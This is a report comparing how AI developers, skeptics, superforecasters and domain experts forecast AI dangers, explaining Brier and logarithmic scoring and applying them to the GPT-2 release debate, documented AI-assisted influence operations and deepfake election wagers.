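# How well AI developers, skeptics, superforecasters and academic experts have forecast the dangers of AI

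## Who made the forecasts and how they can be scored

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have warned since 2019 that people could misuse their models for propaganda, election deception, biological weapons and cyberattacks. (A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT.) Skeptics have called many of these warnings hype. Academic specialists and people who forecast as a hobby or for money have addressed several of the same questions, sometimes with exact probabilities. Many of the forecasts' deadlines had passed by late 2026, so we can compare what each group expected with what happened.

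To show who forecast better, a comparison needs to include how both sides did on the same questions and how sure they were. Most comparisons leave this out and start from a critic's list of either AI companies' warnings that came to nothing or skeptics' assurances that later looked foolish. Suppose a company gives each of ten disasters a 10% chance, and one of them happens. A critic can truthfully report nine false alarms, even though the disasters happened exactly as often as the company forecast.

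### The four groups

A developer is a company that builds the most advanced ("frontier") AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or a person speaking for one. Developers usually issue warnings in the documents that accompany a new model, or in their executives' essays and interviews, and they usually say that a harm "could" happen. They see their models before anyone else does, but their motives are mixed. A warning can advertise a model, since one too dangerous to release sounds powerful, and it can also invite regulation. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the think tank RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that the companies hold the best data on how far AI speeds up AI research, and that their researchers have reasons to play up AI's contribution. Developers also have a reason to mention every possible danger, because a false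 alarm loses them some credibility, while a disaster they failed to mention could hurt them far more.

A skeptic is someone who publicly argued that a particular danger warning was exaggerated. The label applies to one warning at a time, so a computer scientist may doubt that chatbots help terrorists and still expect a wave of AI-assisted hacking. Skeptics mostly write essays and give interviews, and few attach a probability to their claims. This makes "exaggerated" hard to score, because someone who puts a risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% can both use the word to describe a warning of near-certain danger. A skeptic who turns out to be right gains a reputation for good sense, but one who gave no number loses little by being wrong. Other people may be harmed, though, if the reassurance made them careless.

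Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of accuracy. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project picked the top 2% of its volunteers each year and put them on teams together the next. Forecasts also come from prediction platforms such as Metaculus, which pools its users' probabilities, and Polymarket, where people bet real money. Superforecasters and platforms both produce numerical forecasts on questions that have a deadline and written rules for how they will be resolved, or settled, once the outcome is known.

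Forecasters who enter contests or bet on markets have a stronger incentive to be accurate than the other groups, but it is imperfect. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning rather than the chance of being right on each question. Long-range questions tie up bettors' money for years, so few people trade on them, and Sarma and colleagues warn that a rich participant with a stake in the AI industry could move the price.

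Domain experts are researchers or practitioners in the field that a question is about, such as virology, computer security or AI itself. They give their views in papers, surveys and expert panels. Their standing depends on their research and rarely suffers from a bad forecast. Surveys produce numerical forecasts, but the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labor, which sounds like a similar milestone, was 2116.

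The groups overlap, since a virologist may advise a developer and an AI researcher may work for one. This report classifies each forecast by the role in which the person spoke.

The evidence that superforecasters beat experts is weaker than the popularity of that belief suggests. For *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), the research consultancy Arb looked for every study that compared the two groups and found few, of uneven quality. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Arb also examined the often-repeated claim that superforecasters outdid US intelligence analysts by 30%. The study behind that claim had no group made up only of superforecasters. Its winning entry was a formula that weighted many volunteers' forecasts by past accuracy and then pushed the result toward 0% or 100%. The volunteers' plain average did notably worse than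 the analysts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on a later and more direct test, held in 2022, in which superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. So there is no strong reason to trust either group over the other before looking at the particular question.

### Scoring a probability

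Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five of the events they give a 20% chance will happen. To check calibration, researchers sort forecasts into bins, often ten (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened.

The Brier score measures accuracy event by event. Write p for the forecast probability, and y for the outcome: 1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not. Then

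Brier score = (p − y)²

and a forecaster's overall score is the average across events. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, total confidence in the wrong answer scores 1, and a person who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. The meteorologist Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for rain forecasts. His version also adds the squared gap for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, and older scores need halving before anyone compares them with modern ones.

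The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Logarithmic score = −ln(p) if the event happened, −ln(1 − p) if it did not

Lower is also better for the logarithmic score, unless the minus sign is omitted, as some authors do, in which case higher is better. The logarithmic score differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats extreme forecasts. A forecaster who gives a 0% chance to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1 for that event, but a logarithmic score of infinity.

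Both are strictly proper scoring rules. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines these as rules under which a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting their real belief. Under the Brier score, someone who believes the chance is q but announces p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p = q.

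Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten feared events a 20% chance, another gives each 2%, and two of the ten happen. The 20% forecaster's squared error is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 for each event that happened and 0.2² = 0.04 for each that did not, for an average of (2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.16. The 2% forecaster's average is (2 × 0.9604 + 8 × 0.0004) / 10, or about 0.192. The 20% forecaster does better, but by less than most people would guess. The logarithmic scores are further apart, at 0.500 and 0.799.

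The result depends on how many of the ten events happen:

| Events that happened | Brier, 20% forecaster | Brier, 2% forecaster | Logarithmic, 20% forecaster | Logarithmic, 2% forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.040 | 0.0004 | 0.223 | 0.020 |
| One | 0.100 | 0.096 | 0.362 | 0.409 |
| Two | 0.160 | 0.192 | 0.500 | 0.799 |

If one event out of ten happens, a different forecaster wins under each rule, though neither rule is wrong. The logarithmic rule gives a heavier penalty for saying "almost certainly not" about an event that then happens. Whether it should depends partly on how bad it is to be caught unprepared.

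A single event can't establish calibration. If the event doesn't happen, someone who said 2% scores better than someone who said 20%, but an event with a true 20% chance fails to happen four times in five. One outcome can refute only a person who said 0% or 100%. Even with ten independent events that each have a 20% chance, there is about a one in nine chance that none of them happens. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, stress that it takes many questions to tell a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, cites a calculation in which a noisier forecaster beat a perfect one 24% of the time when they were compared on 50 questions.

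Questions about AI reveal less about a forecaster's skill than this arithmetic suggests, because their answers are connected. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster in 2024 facing dozens of questions about American politics in 2025, most of which depended on the presidential election. Anyone who bet everything on the right winner would have scored very well overall. The pace of AI progress affects AI questions in much the same way. Someone who assumed fast progress may be right about mathematics, coding and hacking all at once, but those three correct forecasts are closer to one good guess than to three separate ones.

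### Rare events and the "no change" forecast

Most dangers that people warn about do not happen by the forecast date, so someone who knows nothing about AI will often score well by answering "no change" every time.

If five of 100 feared events happen, a forecaster who said 0% to all of them gets an average Brier score of 0.05. One who knew the base rate (the share of such events that happen) and said 5% to each would score 0.0475, which is only slightly better. A worried forecaster who said 20% to each would score 0.07, worse than either. Most questions in real question sets also resolve no. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), none of the conflict questions about a tenfold spike resolved yes. Even on Metaculus, where people write questions to be interesting, only about 30% of yes-or-no questions resolve yes, according to Bosse and colleagues.

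Brier saw the need for a baseline. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the forecaster scored 0.19 on his 0-to-2 scale. Repeating "30% chance of rain" every time would have scored a worse 0.42, and the difference between the two scores measures the forecaster's skill. Likewise, a skeptic's good record on AI dangers shows skill only if it beats the score from answering "no" every time.

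Average scores can also hide the skill that matters for rare disasters. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin flips scores about 0.125. Another, who has no insight into the rare events but is moderately good at the coin flips, gets a better score of about 0.1. Calibration can mislead too. A forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated, since one of the 100 does. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else is less well calibrated but far more useful. It therefore makes sense to look separately at the few dangers that did happen and check who had rated them as more likely than the others.

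A good score for "no change" is also not an argument against precautions. Sarma and colleagues observe that defense planners prepare even for attacks they think unlikely, because the damage would be so large. A warning that an event has a 5% chance of happening can be accurate and a sound reason to act, even though such events fail to happen 19 times out of 20.

### From words to probabilities

Much of what developers and skeptics have said contains no number. Forecasts without numbers are an old problem in intelligence work. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalls a March 1951 American intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor, but a senior State Department reader took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what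 odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent's remedy was a short table of phrases with odds attached. "Probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" meant about 93%, give or take 6. He gave no odds for "could", "may" and "might", which he kept for things that are neither certain nor impossible. OpenAI used this kind of wording in 2019 when it warned that people could misuse its text-writing model GPT-2 to produce deceptive text in bulk. Only proof that such misuse was impossible would have made the warning false, so it can't be scored, and neither can the claim that "this is hype".

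Some words do carry numbers, because their authors follow a published scale. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out seven terms with a range for each. Squaring the gap at both ends of a range gives the span of Brier scores that a term can earn:

| Term | Probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to about 5% | 0.90–1.00 | under 0.01 |
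| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 0.64–0.81 | 0.01–0.04 |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 0.42–0.56 | 0.06–0.12 |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | 0.25–0.36 | 0.16–0.25 |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | 0.06–0.20 | 0.30–0.56 |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 0.01–0.04 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Almost certain | 95% or more | under 0.01 | 0.90–1.00 |

The table applies only to people who write by that scale. When an executive calls something "likely" in an interview, readers can't tell which range, if any, the speaker had in mind. Readers who don't know the scale may also misread its terms. In a large quiz that Kucharski describes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, guesses varied more for "realistic possibility" than for any other phrase. British analysts also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, separately from the probability. This rating describes how solid the evidence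 is and doesn't change the score.

An unqualified claim with a date, such as "AI will do this by the end of 2025", is easier to score because it turns out either true or false. Taken literally, it is a forecast of 100%, which gets a Brier score of 0 if true and 1 if false. That is harsh on people who were speaking loosely, so it is usually fairer to record the claim as "right" or "wrong" and to give a numerical score only where the speaker gave a number or used a scale.

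### Rules for comparing the groups

Scoring each forecast below starts with the date it was made, its deadline, and the threshold that counts as a yes. The date matters because an outcome is easier to forecast a month ahead than three years ahead, and because developers may already have seen the answer. A company that says models will soon have some ability may already have such a model in its laboratory, which would make its statement partly a report. The threshold matters because a vague question never resolves. Even with rules written in advance, Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse and colleagues. A question such as "Did AI sway an election?" can't be answered until someone defines what counts as swaying. For tests of AI ability, the version tested also matters. Meta once entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on a public leaderboard,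 and the version it released was substantially different.

Picking cases after the fact can also bias the selection. Paleka and colleagues note that news reports favor events that happened over those that did not. A fair selection has to include warnings that did not come true and reassurances that did.

Forecasts of capability and forecasts of harm should be scored separately. A capability forecast is about what an AI system will be able to do and by when, while a harm forecast is about damage in the world, such as an attack, a swayed election or a financial loss. Before a capability causes harm, someone has to get hold of the system, choose to misuse it and get past any defenses. Sarma and colleagues draw a similar distinction between when a capability exists, when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. American factories, for example, began adopting electricity two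 to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. A developer who predicted that AI would write convincing propaganda and a skeptic who predicted that it would not decide any election can therefore both be right.

Forecasts of harm and forecasts of capability also need different baselines. A forecast of "no change" is hard to beat on harm but easy to beat on capability, because AI systems keep improving. On MMLU, a test of expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from about 43% in 2020 to 86.4% in 2023. Capability forecasts should instead be compared with a forecast that the recent trend will continue.

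Warnings can also change what happens. A developer that fears misuse may hold a model back or add safeguards, and a government may tighten its defenses. If no harm follows, the warning looks like a false alarm even though it may have helped prevent the harm. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady pace, became a target that the chip industry worked to meet.

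Forecasters can easily excuse a failed prediction by saying that a precaution prevented the harm, so this claim needs evidence. Anyone making it has to name the precaution, show that it came before the danger period, and explain how it could have stopped the harm. The best check is a comparable model that people could use without the precaution. If such models were freely available and the harm still didn't happen, the precaution deserves little credit. If nobody had access to one, the scorer should record that the harm didn't happen and that the reason is uncertain. Forecasters could avoid much of this problem by giving one probability with the precaution and another without it, but they seldom do.

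On many of these warnings, one of the four groups said nothing that can be graded, often because nobody asked. This report leaves those gaps empty rather than guessing what the group would have said, because such guesses can be wrong. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the participants most worried about AI overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

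## GPT-2 and machine-written propaganda

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a person gave it, and declined to publish the full version. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), more than ten times as many as the model before it. Its writing could stay coherent for a page or more. On subjects common in its training text, such as Brexit, about half its attempts were reasonable, though it sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water.

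### What OpenAI said

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI wrote that it was withholding the trained GPT-2 model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and releasing a much smaller version instead. It said it could "imagine" people using such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, automate abusive or fake social media posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). Accounts of this episode usually say that OpenAI called GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", which is stronger than the wording OpenAI used in this post.

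OpenAI also expressed doubt: "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It called the decision an experiment and admitted that other researchers could rebuild the model. It claimed only that the delay would limit how many organizations had the model at first and give everyone more time to discuss the implications.

The stronger version came from headlines. According to The Next Web, OpenAI later explained that it had not known GPT-2 to be dangerous but couldn't be sure it was safe, and that it was mostly worried about text generators in general. The Next Web still partly blamed OpenAI for sending journalists a single email that mixed news of GPT-2 with a discussion of the ethics of releasing models.

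In its announcement, OpenAI said that language models were getting easier to steer toward fluent, customized text in bulk, and that more data and computing power would probably improve them further. It also warned that people could use them to deceive, but gave no date, scale or probability. But OpenAI withheld the model for some months, which makes sense only if misuse within those months seemed a real possibility.

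### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages: a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside partners studied how people might misuse the model.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether readers believed news stories written by GPT-2. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked the best samples, as a propagandist might. In a follow-up, the Cornell researchers used an automatic filter instead and combined ratings of clarity, accuracy and believability into a credibility score. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model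 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model. Readers who noticed errors often explained them away because the story seemed plausible, so articles did not have to be accurate to convince people.

The Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism and extremism tried to make GPT-2 write extremist propaganda. Its researchers collected four sets of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist) and fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of the model on each. They compared the copies' vocabulary and topics and found that each copy picked up the ideas of its ideology fairly quickly. This was good evidence that extremists could use the model, but it did not show that any had.

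OpenAI's own detector recognized text from the full model about 95% of the time. That is too low for a social network where people write most of the posts. If 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds, it flags 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones, so about five out of six flags are false. At 99.9% accuracy, about nine in ten flags would be correct. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

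When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no code or instructions for doing it. In the accompanying report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI conceded that threats from less skilled actors were "not as immediate as we previously thought". It added that governments and sophisticated criminals might be working undetected. It also expected someone eventually to build an easy public tool for producing text in bulk, which would let unskilled people misuse the technology, but said the timing was hard to predict.

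The delay probably prevented little harm. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and from November anyone could download the full model. The harm did not visibly follow even then, so the nine-month delay can't explain its absence. The propaganda campaigns that developers exposed years later ran on much more capable systems. The delay did produce research on credibility and detection before the largest version was public.

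### What the critics disputed

Some critics thought the danger was overblown. On February 19, 2019, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, posted a joke that "every new human can potentially be used to generate fake news" and asked whether people should stop having babies. The Next Web quoted him and called GPT-2 "impressive, not terrifying". It also credited the AI researcher Anima Anandkumar with saying that she worried more about fake news about AI than about fake news written by AI.

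Others objected to OpenAI's conduct. Matt Gardner, a language-processing researcher, complained on the same day that journalists had seen the large model but no researcher he knew of had, and concluded that "they intentionally blew it up". His accusation was about publicity, and it could be fair even if the warning was correct.

Jeremy Howard (2019), a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics in the field had mostly reacted badly and had accused OpenAI of withholding the model to generate "media hype". Howard, however, wrote on February 15, "I'm sure it will be used maliciously", and he thought the most likely culprit was a foreign power expanding its existing disinformation campaigns. He said he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model.

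Howard's uncertainty came from an estimate that renting ten servers for a month would cost about $50,000, and that trial and error might double that. A government could easily afford $100,000, but a small organization trying to build defenses could not. Withholding the model would therefore allow perhaps two months of preparation, and would mainly keep it from people who posed little threat. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had recreated GPT-2 and published it, argued similarly in MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. The University of Washington researchers behind GROVER, a similar model that wrote fake news, also argued for releasing large models, because theirs recognized its own output and that of its smaller versions with 92% accuracy.

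Others supported caution. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a group OpenAI belonged to, called the staged release "a useful experiment". An essay in the AI magazine The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, defended the decision on the grounds that researchers have to consider how people will misuse what they publish. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, adopted a similar staged release, and so did the GROVER team, despite arguing for openness.

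| Who | Was the danger real? | Was withholding the model right? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possibly | Not sure, but did it |
| LeCun | Mocked the idea | No |
| Howard | Yes, "sure" of misuse | Undecided |
| Cohen | Wanted research on countermeasures | No |
| GROVER's researchers | Yes | Argued for release, but staged their own |
| The Gradient | Yes | Yes |

None of these people gave a probability. Howard's "sure" comes closest, since it implies a probability close to 100%, but he set no deadline. This case also includes no superforecasters. Without probabilities, the predictions can't be given Brier scores and can only be compared with what had happened by particular dates.

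### The record from 2019 to 2025

At the end of 2019, the forecast of GPT-2's capabilities looked sound, since the model could write propaganda that many readers believed. But no campaign was known to have used it, so the forecast of harm did not look sound, and someone judging the dispute then would have favored LeCun.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, was the easy public tool that OpenAI had expected in 2019. People no longer needed technical skill to produce fluent text in bulk. One visible result was fake news sites. *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) cites an academic study that found more than 1,200 AI-generated fake news sites by 2024, a tenfold rise. In the same study, readers could not tell AI-written election disinformation from human journalism in more than half of the cases tested. By this point the warning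 was right about what models could do and at least some of what people would do with them. However, the number of sites doesn't measure how many people read them.

Evidence about readers comes mostly from developers' threat reports, which describe the accounts a company has banned and what their owners were doing. Developers often rate propaganda campaigns on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, a think tank. A Category One campaign stays on one platform and reaches nobody beyond its own accounts. A Category Two campaign usually appears on several platforms but still has no real audience, and a Category Three campaign shows some signs of one. Campaigns in the higher categories, up to Six, break into the mainstream. In May 2024 OpenAI described five operations, from China, Iran, Israel and Russia, that had used its models mainly to write posts and comments. None rated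 above Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), and OpenAI found no meaningful increase in their audiences from using its services.

These reports have gaps because a developer can see only its own users and cannot monitor people who run freely downloadable models on their own computers. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that OpenAI had exposed in October 2024, whose operators later returned and made their videos with other companies' tools. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that leaked documents suggested the Chinese company GoLaxy was using AI to build influence operations aimed at Taiwan and Hong Kong. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, said at the time that the speed and scale were unlike anything seen before. He was describing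 how propagandists make and deliver their material, not whether anyone believes it.

### The campaigns of 2026

Developers published much fuller accounts in the second half of 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a sham research institute. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered several influence operations that had used its model, Claude. On October 8, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described a Russian and an Iranian campaign. The ratings below are the developers' own.

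| Reported by | Campaign | Evidence of reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Russian-promoted "International Burke Institute" | Few views per post; 10,000–20,000 followers on typical Telegram channels | Low Three |
| Anthropic, September | French agency with about 70 fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, most with little engagement | Two |
| Anthropic, September | Election platform aimed at Malaysia, with about 1,000 fake accounts | No sign of a real audience; operators' own view counts unverified | Two |
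| Anthropic, September | Three operations tied to Iranian state bodies | Channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards spread the content | Three |
| OpenAI, October | Iranian operation with seven fake journalists | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | Four for articles, Two for comments |
| OpenAI, October | Russian front organization in Latin America | Press coverage, fact-checks and official denials | Five |

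By now all four of the misuses OpenAI had imagined in 2019 were happening. The French agency's network published misleading news. The Iranian state operations falsely attributed claims to Western research institutions such as RAND and Brookings. The Malaysian platform automated fake social media activity, and one request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. Anthropic also found a Russian espionage group using AI to run much of its phishing.

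The October cases reached furthest. OpenAI had seldom rated a campaign above One or Two before, as Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, noted. The Russian campaign tried mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, it spread a fake recording in which a water company employee claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government issued a denial. (The next section covers fake sound and video.)

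It is less clear how much AI contributed to that success. The Russians' front organization, the Social Research Center, employed people in Latin America who apparently didn't know whom they worked for. Those employees, rather than an AI model, wrote much of what it published, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). ChatGPT did help the operators forge leaked documents and script the recordings, but they mainly used it to write reports to their superiors, according to *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's account. In those reports they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI itself judged that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". The campaign might have done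 nearly as well without a chatbot, so its rating, the highest in the table, is weak evidence for the 2019 warning.

The Iranian campaign is more informative because the same operators used ChatGPT in two ways. They polished long articles with it, which they pitched to editors under false names, and they generated batches of social media comments. The articles appeared in real outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, although they often drew few reactions. Hardly anyone responded to the comments. OpenAI also finds, across the 30 covert operations it has exposed since 2024, that campaigns that get material into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts.

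This goes against one part of the 2019 warning. OpenAI had worried about deceptive language "at scale", but producing text at scale turned out to be easier than finding readers. The French network published thousands of articles that almost nobody read. Russian state media had far less trouble, because Claude was helping staff whose channels already had an audience. Propagandists also did not always find it worthwhile to generate text. When OpenAI checked 36 articles on the Burke Institute's website, it found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere on the internet.

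The 2019 forecasts about detection have proved more accurate. OpenAI expected that investigators would eventually be unable to identify machine-written text by its wording and would need metadata, such as when accounts post and which computers they share. Anthropic linked the French network's sites through their shared hosting, and noticed that the sites had published almost identical articles within three minutes of one another. These cases also complicate Howard's and Cohen's argument for open release, because developers caught many of the operators through records kept by the service they were using. A downloaded copy of GPT-2 would not have kept such records.

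It is still unknown whether any of this changed minds. Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion is still in question. The Breakout Scale can't settle that question, because a government may deny a false story that few people believed.

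### Jack Clark's retrospective

Jack Clark was OpenAI's policy director in 2019, signed the GPT-2 announcement and later helped found Anthropic. In June 2024 he looked back on the episode in an essay that Willison (2024) quotes at length in *GPT-2 five years later*. Clark argued that forecasts based on a good understanding of the technology do come true "at some point", but that people in his field have a poor record of predicting the timing, scale and severity of the harm. He thought this was a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify policy today.

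The GPT-2 case supports him on timing. OpenAI held the model back for nine months, but it didn't publish a detailed account of propagandists using its models until more than five years after the warning. Misuse may have started earlier and gone unnoticed or unreported before 2024. The cost of building a GPT-2 fell from around $100,000, by Howard's estimate, to about $20 by the time of Clark's essay.

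Clark was half right about scale. The volume of machine-written text grew as OpenAI feared, but the audience for most known campaigns did not. Severity is harder to judge, because OpenAI did not specify in its 2019 announcement how bad the damage would be. The outcome up to mid-2024 was mild compared with the headlines. But the campaigns of October 2026 reached further than anything OpenAI had reported when Clark wrote, so his verdict on severity was provisional.

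Clark's first claim, that such forecasts come true eventually, is the weakest because, without a deadline, it can never be proved wrong. Even an event with only a 10% chance of happening each year has a 52% chance of happening at least once within seven years and an 88% chance within twenty.

Clark advised great caution about giving governments new powers, which they rarely give up. But he still supported the 2019 announcement's call for governments to monitor AI's abilities and effects, which they can do without knowing when harms will arrive.

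### Scoring a warning that comes true late

One way to score a warning like this is to turn it into a yearly question. Suppose three forecasters are asked every January whether someone will document a state propaganda campaign written with AI that year. The answer is no from 2019 to 2023 and yes from 2024 to 2026. The first forecaster is alarmed and says 50% every year, while the second is dismissive and says 5% every year. The third says 5% in 2019 and 2020, 10% in 2021, 20% in 2022, 30% in 2023 and 50% from 2024 on.

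| Forecaster | Average Brier score through 2023 | Through 2024 | Through 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed, always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Dismissive, always 5% | 0.003 | 0.153 | 0.340 |
| Rising from 5% to 50% | 0.029 | 0.066 | 0.112 |

The dismissive forecaster has the best score through 2023 and still leads the alarmed one after the first "yes" outcome, but finishes last. Which of the two looks wiser depends on the closing date, so a critic writing in 2020 and a defender writing in 2026 can each produce an honest scorecard. The third forecaster finishes with the best score because they raised their estimate as the models improved, while the other two didn't change theirs in eight years.

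OpenAI gave no yearly numbers, so its warning has to be judged separately for GPT-2 and for language models in general. The warning was not borne out for GPT-2 itself. OpenAI was right that propagandists would use language models, but the effect on public opinion is still an open question. Later campaigns run on ChatGPT count in OpenAI's favor only because it wrote in 2019 about "large language models" as a class and expected them to improve.

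The skeptics' record is also mixed. Those who said that GPT-2 was nothing to fear were right about that model. Anyone who took LeCun's joke to mean that propagandists would have no use for such models had been proved wrong by 2024, but skeptics who doubted only that machine-written propaganda would persuade many people have not yet been proved wrong. Howard's specific predictions were the most accurate. He expected others to copy the model within months and foreign powers to be among the main users, and both happened, but the audience figures have not shown the dramatic escalation he feared.

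## Deepfakes in elections, 2018 to 2026

A deepfake is an AI-made image, video or sound recording in which a person appears to do or say something they did not. Before OpenAI announced GPT-2, people already feared that a deepfake would upset an election. Their forecasts are easier to check than forecasts about machine-written text, because elections have dates and several people and platforms placed bets or gave probabilities on what would happen by then.

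### The 2018 wager

In June 2018 Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale, bet Tim Hwang, an AI policy researcher, that a deepfake would seriously disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world before the end of the year. Crootof would receive a Manhattan cocktail if she won. The bet required the video to pass 2 million views before anyone debunked it, according to a Wired report that Political Wire quoted.

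These terms were more specific than most AI warnings because they included a deadline and a number. They still left room for argument, since view counts don't show whether people believed a video. A clip that 3 million people watched and laughed at might have counted, but a convincing one that reached 50,000 voters in a close local race would not have. The bet is also weak evidence of how confident either person was, because at even stakes Crootof only needed to think the chance was above 50%, and Hwang below.

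Metaculus asked about nearly the same event in *Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate*. Its 81 forecasters gave a 20% chance that a deepfake of someone running for national office in 2018 would get at least 2 million views. Unlike the wager, the question covered only American candidates and counted views that came after a debunking. It resolved no, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.04.

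In December 2018, Hwang noted in *Don't Worry About Deepfakes. Worry About Why People Fall for Them* that deepfakes had not appeared in the US midterm elections. The wager covered the whole world, but no video from another country's campaign is known to have met its terms either, so Hwang appears to have won. He then bet that deepfakes would make no significant appearance in the 2020 elections, and suggested that they might never pose a significant threat.

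Others expected the danger to arrive in 2020. Defense One's *How Deepfakes Could Disrupt the 2020 US Election* (2019) quoted John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who thought deepfakes would feature in that election and could have disastrous consequences for it. But two months before the vote, Hwang and Watts (2020), in *Deepfakes are coming for American democracy. Here's how we can prepare*, reported that true deepfakes had not played a major role so far. Politicians were sharing cruder fakes instead. On August 30, Steve Scalise, a Republican leader in the House of Representatives, posted a misleadingly edited video that distorted Joe Biden's views on defunding the police, and a White House official posted one that made Biden seem to fall asleep during a television interview.

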